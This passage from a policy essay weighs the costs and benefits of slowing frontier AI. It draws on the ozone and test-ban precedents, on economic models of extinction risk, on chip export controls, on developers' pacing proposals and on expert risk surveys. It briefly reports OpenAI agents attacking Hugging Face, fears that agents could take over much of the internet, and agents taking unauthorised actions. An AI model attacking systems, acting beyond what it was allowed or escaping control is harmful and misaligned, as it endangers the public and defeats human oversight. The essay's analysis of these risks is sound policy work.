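The CFC figures come from Sunstein. He takes the American estimate from the EPA, in 1985 dollars. His world estimate draws on a 1997 Canadian study, so it is treated here as 1997 dollars. The American Y2K figure comes from the Commerce Department, and the worldwide figure from the consultancy Gartner. The climate range comes from the IPCC's 2022 report and excludes the damage that cutting emissions would prevent.

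Most of these totals built up over years or decades, so the yearly burden was lighter than the shares suggest. Replacing CFCs costs about 0.01% of world output a year from 1987 to 2060. The test ban also placed little burden on the weapons laboratories, because the United States had been testing underground since 1957 and the treaty mainly required more of the same. Climate change is the only case where the remedy costs more than 1% of world output every year, and it is also the case where action came late.

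Ozone also stands out for its benefits. The EPA valued the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion in 1985 dollars, about 170 times the cost, mostly because it expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. The Center for Progressive Reform's *a(broad) perspective* cites a lower EPA estimate of $20 in health benefits for each dollar spent. Lieberman argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the health threat was greatly exaggerated and the costs unnecessarily high. Even if the EPA overstated the benefits a hundredfold, however, the treaty would still have been worth signing for the United States. The costs also turned out lower than expected because companies found better substitutes, and Resources for the Future's *the successful international response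 to stratospheric ozone depletion* reports limited economic disruption.

The Kyoto Protocol had no such margin. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* reports that some studies in the late 1990s estimated the United States could meet its target at negligible cost, while others described the treaty as "economic disarmament". Current estimates of the cost of restraining AI are at least as far apart.

### What AI is expected to bring

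The AI industry is already large. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion. Together, these revenues equal about 0.1% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or about 0.6% of world output, according to Tom's Hardware.

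Neither figure measures what people would give up under restraint. Most proposals would let companies keep selling the models they have, and the money, steel and electricity that go into data centres could produce something else. But users often gain more from a product than they pay for it. The loss depends more on how much future models would add to economic growth.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast a year earlier that it would add 7% to world output over a similar period. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) assumes growth of 10% a year, compared with 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Jones says he chose a high number to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary of that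 paper, cites a tentative 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100.

How much of this a society would lose depends on the kind of restraint:

- A delay postpones the gains. If AI would eventually make the economy 7% larger, a year's delay costs about 7% of one year's output, because the economy still gets there, a year late.
- A cap leaves existing models in use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms take decades to absorb a new technology, a cap would cost little at first. The loss would grow each year, as the models that developers could have built pulled further ahead of the permitted ones.
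- A permanent ban loses the gains in every later year. A ban on superintelligence alone would lose only what narrower systems could not provide, but nobody knows how much that is.

The medical benefits that restraint would delay are harder to value. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay would lead to a huge number of preventable deaths. But new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly. Where trials are the bottleneck, new cures could still arrive during a year without new models.

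### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should go on using an AI that makes everybody richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. The society should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is only 6%, and the society should carry on. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and it should stop at once.

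As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How long the society should continue depends largely on how fast v rises. In one common model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. With a 1% yearly risk, the society should continue for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. In another standard model, where welfare has a ceiling, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration. His more robust finding is that, if welfare has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth cannot justify a large chance of extinction.

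Longer lives are the main exception. Someone already rich gains little from more money but a good deal from another decade of life, so an AI that reduced mortality could justify much larger risks.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should spend on safety if it develops AI anyway. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. He then allows for the possibility that spending achieves little. In his main example, AI poses a 1% existential risk within ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of output every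 year, even if nobody cares about future generations.

He also ran ten million simulations with other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or the spending barely reduced it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different method. They find that even if the risk is about 1%, it is worth giving up at least 10% of consumption each year to be safe.

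These sums are huge by the standards of past remedies. One percent of American output is now about $300 billion a year, more than the country spent on all its Y2K repairs. Jones compares them with the response to Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of output, largely by staying at home. But people knew roughly how staying at home would protect them. Nobody knows whether AI safety researchers could use $300 billion a year productively, and Jones had to guess how much safety the money would buy.

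### The case against waiting

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

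(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medical miracle. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure comes from a calculation that compares launching now with never launching, so he does not conclude that anyone should launch at that risk. His later models allow people to wait while safety improves, and the best delay is then usually between a few months and a few years. The delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, developers should build the system quickly and then pause before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors.

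In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Part of the dispute is about whose interests count, since Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Averages are also a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom grants that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and when he allows for this caution, the delays get longer. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

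The paper shows that delay harms people, which supporters of restraint sometimes forget. It is less useful for judging the pauses now under discussion, because it assumes that superintelligence would bring the cures, and no one can say how soon after its arrival patients would get them.

### A break-even example

The same reasoning gives a simple test. Restraint pays if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > benefits forgone

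Jones values an American life at $10 million, about 120 times American output per head. If people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of output per head, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be a loss equivalent to about 120 years of world output. A year's delay that cost 1.2 years of output would then break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

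The next table applies the test to the four growth forecasts. The inputs are illustrative and include the assumption that fast growth lasts ten years in the two highest forecasts. The last column gives the total losses from a permanent ban, with future losses discounted by 3% a year.

| Effect of AI over ten years | Lost to a one-year delay, in years of output | Fall in risk needed for the delay, in percentage points | Fall in risk needed for a permanent ban, in percentage points |
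|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% to output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adds 7% to output | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Growth of 10% a year, not 2% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 31 |
| Growth of 30% a year, not 2% | 10 | 9 | More than 100, so it never pays |

Under the two highest growth forecasts, restraint can be worthwhile with a smaller reduction in risk if extra money matters less to richer people. With Jones's ceiling on welfare, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by only 0.4 percentage points if growth would be 10%, and by 0.8 points if it would be 30%. A permanent ban would have to reduce it by about 15 points at 10% growth and 25 points at 30%.

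But the medical gains lost during a delay raise the reduction in AI risk needed to justify it. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by nearly 0.08 percentage points more. If AI would have prevented almost all of them, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.75 percentage points more.

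If a one-year delay reduced the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.5%, the reduction would be worth 0.6 years of output, or about $70 trillion. That is many times the cost of the delay under either of the modest growth forecasts. If AI would bring growth of 10%, the delay would cost more than it is worth when every dollar counts equally, but would be narrowly worthwhile with the ceiling on welfare. Even with the ceiling, it would narrowly fail to be worthwhile if AI would also have prevented a tenth of deaths.

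Every threshold would be ten times higher if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and lower if we gave weight to future generations. The inputs are also connected. Jones observes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten human existence, so it would be odd to combine the highest growth forecast with a negligible risk. People who expect little from AI cannot say that a short delay would sacrifice much, although they can reasonably doubt that it would prevent anything.

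### Why a good bargain may not persuade governments

Even if the world as a whole would gain from restraint, the companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would not. They bought chips that lose value within a few years, expecting to use them to train and sell stronger models. These companies know exactly what a delay would cost them and can tell legislators, while the benefit would be spread across everyone else, making each person only slightly safer.

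The country that slows first has a similar problem. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained $1,352 billion from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it could afford to act first. If the United States delayed AI and China did not, the risk might fall by 0.1 points instead of 0.5. An American delay would then pass the break-even test on the two modest growth forecasts and fail on the other two. The test also excludes any military or commercial lead the country gave up, which is probably what worries officials most.

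Reducing the cost of restraint would only partly solve this. Orszag and Dinan observed that a worldwide carbon price would lower the total cost of climate policy but would be much less likely to change which countries stood to benefit. Ozone negotiators dealt with an uneven bargain by paying poorer countries, and Sunstein puts the initial funding at $400 million. It is less obvious whom an AI agreement should compensate. Countries without frontier developers have no such companies to protect, but their citizens might gain the most from growth and better medicine. In Jones's model, poorer people have more reason to gamble on a dangerous technology because extra income is worth more to them.

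Many safety measures cost far less than any of this. Companies can test models before release, report incidents and protect a model's parameters from theft without giving up much capability. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, about 0.02% of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026. Spending a tenth of that investment on safety would cost about $72 billion, or 0.06% of world output, a smaller share than the Y2K repairs took. The reply to Miotti in Persuasion favours clear government standards with procedures that keep costs to companies low. At these prices, the argument for such standards depends little on growth forecasts.

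Cheap measures can lead to expensive ones. Testing a model costs little, but if the model fails, the developer has to give up sales. A government that required testing but was unwilling to stop a release would gain information but not much safety. Bostrom's short pause after a system is finished might be a reasonable compromise, because it would come when researchers could learn most, though also when the developer had the most money at stake.

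Better estimates of how much a given form of restraint reduces the risk would change the dispute most. People argue far more about the size of the risk, but a 20% chance of extinction is no reason for a pause that would leave it at 20%. Better growth forecasts would also help, although if welfare has a ceiling, no forecast raises the risk reduction needed to justify a one-year delay above about 0.8 percentage points, leaving aside the medical gains. A pause could even increase the risk. Bostrom lists several ways: work could move to less careful developers or to the military, or faster chips could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. But if a year of research on a finished model would halve a 5% risk, the delay would be justified under every forecast except 30% growth with every dollar counted equally.

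If developers reported how often their agents take unauthorised actions, researchers could start on this estimate now. They could compare models of similar ability from successive years and see how much a year of safety work reduces the rate. Even a rough figure would be better than the guesses economists now have to use.

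## Whether AI has few producers with something else to sell

Much of the cost of restraint would fall on the companies that build frontier AI and its chips. The ozone agreement also threatened an industry's sales, but only about a dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest expected to profit from the replacements. Parts of the AI industry are far more concentrated, but it is much harder to say what AI developers could sell instead.

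### Counting the producers

A frontier model is the product of a long supply chain. ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make processors that Nvidia and others design. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors fast enough to keep them busy. Data centre owners install the finished chips, and developers use them to train models.

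| Layer | Main producers | Concentration compared with CFC makers |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Much higher |
| Factories for leading AI chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind; SMIC in China makes less advanced chips | Much higher |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Higher |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei in China | Higher |
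| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in the United States; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and a few others in China | Similar in number, but easier to join |
| Largest data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI; Chinese cloud companies | Lower, since anyone with enough money, power and chips can build one |

Nvidia's chips supply more than half of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with DuPont's quarter of the CFC market.

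Developers are harder to count because the number depends on how far behind a company can fall and still matter. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. Two is probably too few. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and claims the latest ranks first on an index of coding ability. The same article quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

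If he is right, competitors would soon fill most of the gap left by a single developer that stopped. The layers further up the supply chain meet both parts of the "few producers" test, because a handful of companies control the supply and newcomers would need many years to replace it. Some of those companies also depend less on AI than others do. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, so it could survive a limit on AI chips better than Nvidia could.

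### How the number of producers grows

AI capabilities spread fastest through open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, although a model that matches another on tests can still be less useful at work. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, developers cannot recall them, even if they all agree to.

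Training also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability was halving about every eight months. If that continued, the cost of matching a model that took $1 billion to train would be

$1 billion × 2<sup>−t/8</sup>

after t months, or about $125 million after two years and $16 million after four. Cheaper chips would bring it down further. The newest models still cost more each year, so the frontier could stay in a few hands while any particular dangerous ability came within reach of hundreds of companies. Governments that relied on the consent of a few developers would have to get it before then.

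Chips already sold are another difficulty. By the end of 2025 the world had AI chips with the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem with old refrigerators, which kept leaking CFCs long after production stopped. But a refrigerator could leak only the gas it held, whereas a chip can train new models until it fails or costs too much to run.

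Even ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

### How American export controls use the narrow points

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It can apply the rules to foreign companies because it claims authority over chips made with American technology, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional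 Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories and packaging companies do more of the checking. They had to presume that an advanced chip was meant for a data centre unless its designer was approved or they could show otherwise. A few factories could then screen many chip designers.

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing time in other countries. A 2023 rule barred exports of chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly forbid a data centre in Malaysia from selling computing time to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

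A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 750 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

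The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. A foreign data centre that later starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission for that change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres with pooled resources count as one, and that advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence unless they go to a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

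The limit is low for frontier training but high enough to be useful. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A company that stayed just below the new limit could repeat that run in about five months. The same rule removed a control the government had never enforced, on exporting the parameters of closed models. American export policy therefore relies almost entirely on controlling hardware.

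One government can write such rules quickly because it doesn't need China's consent, but it can also abandon them quickly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and the November rule formally repealed it.

The bigger difference from an agreement is that China cannot recover access to American chips by limiting its own AI. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that stayed out could recover its trade in CFCs by joining and accepting the same limits as everyone else. The chip controls also place no limit on what American developers build, and they give China good reasons to make its own chips and to retaliate. Days after the new rule appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has supply chokepoints of its own. The Straits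 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. At a summit on 19 November, the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls. These aims are compatible for the United States, because a larger lead makes it easier to slow down, but China would have to accept a limit while staying behind. Washington could make the controls part of a bargain by offering chips for monitored data centres in return for limits on training. Exporters now have to keep records of who uses a foreign data centre, which would provide some of the verification such a bargain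 would need.

### What a developer could sell instead

DuPont's replacements for CFCs were likely to earn good profits, worked well enough for most customers and were hard to copy. AI developers have several possible substitutes, but none has all three advantages.

| Possible substitute | Profit | Performance | Protection from imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | High in a few fields, such as drug design | Often better at one task, but no help with others | Strong where the result is a patented drug |
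| Less autonomous systems | Lower, because many customers pay for unattended work | Similar on short tasks, worse on long ones | Weak |
| Existing models, improved more slowly | High at first, if rivals slow down too | About the same as today | Fades as open-weight models catch up |
| Safety itself | Small, unless laws or customers demand it | Hard for users to notice | Some technical knowledge, but developers publish much of the research |

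Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how good a narrow system can be. Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses later versions to design drugs, and patents on those drugs would protect its income much as DuPont's patents did. But a company that now sells one model to programmers, lawyers and students would need many narrow products to replace that model.

A less autonomous system might propose each step and wait for a person to approve it. Any rival could copy that feature or win customers by leaving it out. Developers would therefore sell such systems widely only if a rule required all of them to.

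Improving existing models more slowly is the alternative that comes closest on profit. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went into research and training. Developers that all slowed down could therefore save a great deal without losing many customers to one another. Competition lawyers worry about agreements to slow down for the same reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a court could treat one as a conspiracy to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect companies.

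Even if a slowdown were legal, AI developers would profit from it only while their competitors stayed behind. DuPont's CFC replacements let it leave a crowded market. AI developers are in the opposite position, because competitors will soon be able to copy their existing models and they need the next model to stay ahead. If a slowdown left out the makers of open-weight models, the leaders' main product would become a cheap commodity.

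Amodei hopes that companies can compete on safety. He says that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in copying it. He also wants developers to publish safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Such copying is good for safety but gives Anthropic little of the protection that patents gave DuPont. Evaluators may find it easier than developers do to make a business of safety. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

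### Developers who ask for limits

Several AI developers have asked for restraint, even though they have no good substitute to sell and might be expected to fight limits as CFC makers did at first. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the phrase that September and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, shared limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

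He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also says that with coordinated pacing, developers would not necessarily lose their commercial advantage, nor the United States its lead.

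The heads of the other companies agreed to different things:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and promised to admit evaluators too.
- Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would leave the companies free to use those abilities themselves.
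- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed to the right path, as Common Dreams reports, but made no commitment in that post.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited his own company's delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 30 November both leading companies went further. Amodei called for a law that would let officials or licensed testers block dangerous models and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety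 methods improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the proposals differ mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on agreement among developers and Anthropic on law.

### Concern, advantage or a common rule

Many people at these companies do seem worried. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says that more senior employees there are generally more concerned. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

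The delay itself is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that new versions of its Fable and Mythos models still came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The piece accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors saw the delay as a cost.

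Critics see calls to slow or regulate AI as attempts to gain a commercial advantage. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. *The American Conservative* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers, while large companies could afford to comply. The three bills Amodei supports to tighten export controls would also hurt his Chinese competitors, whatever their value for national security.

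Other parts of his proposal don't fit this reading well. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Limits that apply only to frontier models would also not affect most newcomers until they had nearly caught up.

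The companies' wish for a rule that binds everyone explains more of what they have done. OpenAI complains that it makes large safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants in law, which makes sense if it will accept the longer wait only when competitors must do the same. DuPont wanted a treaty for much the same reason. This explanation is compatible with the companies being sincerely worried, and with their having some hope of gain.

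Future conduct could show which motive is strongest. Concern alone, if it is enough, would lead Anthropic to extend its delay beyond January if the safety work were unfinished, even if Google and OpenAI kept training. Anthropic might also adopt the 60-day wait without a law requiring it. A company seeking an advantage would support rules that burden newcomers and open-weight models while lobbying to weaken the rules that bind the company itself. A company that mainly wants a common rule would accept outside checks and real penalties, provided that its rivals faced them too.

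OpenAI's proposal does not yet pass that last test. Diario TI notes that it gives no first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its results, which competitors would like to see. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, and outsiders cannot verify figures that come from OpenAI's own code.

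Access for evaluators is an earlier test, because both companies promised it in September. Zvi finds that they have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. A planned Senate bill, which Common Dreams reported on in September, may soon provide a harder test, because it would let the government block the release of unsafe models. A developer that wants a rule binding everyone should support that power even when its own model is the next due for release.

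## Whether experts agree enough on AI risk

Experts disagree about how great the danger from advanced AI is. Grey and Segerie list individual estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). This disagreement isn't necessarily a reason for legislators to wait before creating a power to block unsafe models. Governments have acted on other dangers while scientists were still arguing, and they delayed on climate change long after the main scientific question was settled.

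### How much agreement past decisions had

When diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987, chemists largely agreed that CFCs destroy ozone, but they were much less sure how much ozone would be lost. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had forecast an eventual loss of about 16%, and in 1984 it cut that forecast to between 2% and 4%. No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and in 1987 scientists still disagreed about its cause.

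Flights into the Antarctic ozone hole that season did much to settle its cause. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, published its review of the ground and satellite records. The panel found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe, and attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to man-made chlorine.

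Physicists could measure nuclear fallout and knew where it came from, but they disagreed about what a small dose did to people. In 1956 geneticists advising the National Academy of Sciences concluded that any radiation reaching the reproductive organs did some harm. Two years later Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight, while Linus Pauling predicted many thousands of deaths and birth defects. The United Nations' committee on radiation could not say in 1958 whether a safe dose existed, so it calculated the harm under both assumptions. Scientists had not settled the question when governments signed the test ban in 1963, and they still disagree about very low doses.

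Climate scientists reached much firmer agreement, but it led to less action. In 1990 the IPCC thought it would take a decade or more to detect human-caused warming unequivocally. By 1995 it saw a discernible human influence on the climate, by 2007 it considered human activity very likely to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called the human influence unequivocal. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1995 and 2021.

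AI experts disagree about the remedy as well as the danger. With ozone depletion and nuclear fallout, experts at least agreed about what the remedy would do. Nobody seriously doubted that making fewer CFCs would put less chlorine into the stratosphere, or that testing fewer nuclear weapons in the air would produce less fallout.

### What surveys of AI experts find

The largest regular survey comes from AI Impacts, an American research project. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and it analysed 1,580 replies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question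 combined, about half the researchers gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median in the 2023 survey had been 5% and the average 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, while the average rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far.

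Only about a tenth of those invited replied in 2024, so the results may overrepresent people who worry about AI. Checks on the 2023 survey showed that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, and the project's leader defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event where an openly self-selected audience gave very different answers, with an average estimate of about 50% before anyone had spoken.

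The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). At the time of LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. The Institute also questions superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record in many fields. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' forecasts also fell far short of those of the heads of AI companies.

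Another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The results in the last row below come from *New paper*, the researchers' summary of the study.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
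| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power, with no date | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May and June 2026 | An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| The same experts | An AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% (median) |
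| Noetel's experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, losses over $100 billion or comparable intangible harm, within five years | Above 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk, out of 24 |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The definitions matter a great deal, because a cyberattack costing $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the last row but fall far short of one in the first. Experts agree much more about serious harm than about extinction. Even superforecasters, who tend to be more sceptical, put the chance of the event in the third row at 70%.

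The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It treats misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects as real risks that need to be studied and managed. It concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The report is a useful record of that disagreement, but it gives legislators no figure for the likelihood.

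That September, a smaller group of more than 20 researchers went further in a joint paper on the pace of AI. The group included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. The paper shows that some leading academics and company scientists share a concern, but it doesn't show how common that concern is, because the group's members chose to take part.

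### Three disputes inside one number

A single estimate of catastrophe combines separate judgements, which can be written roughly as

chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI arrives × chance that it then escapes control

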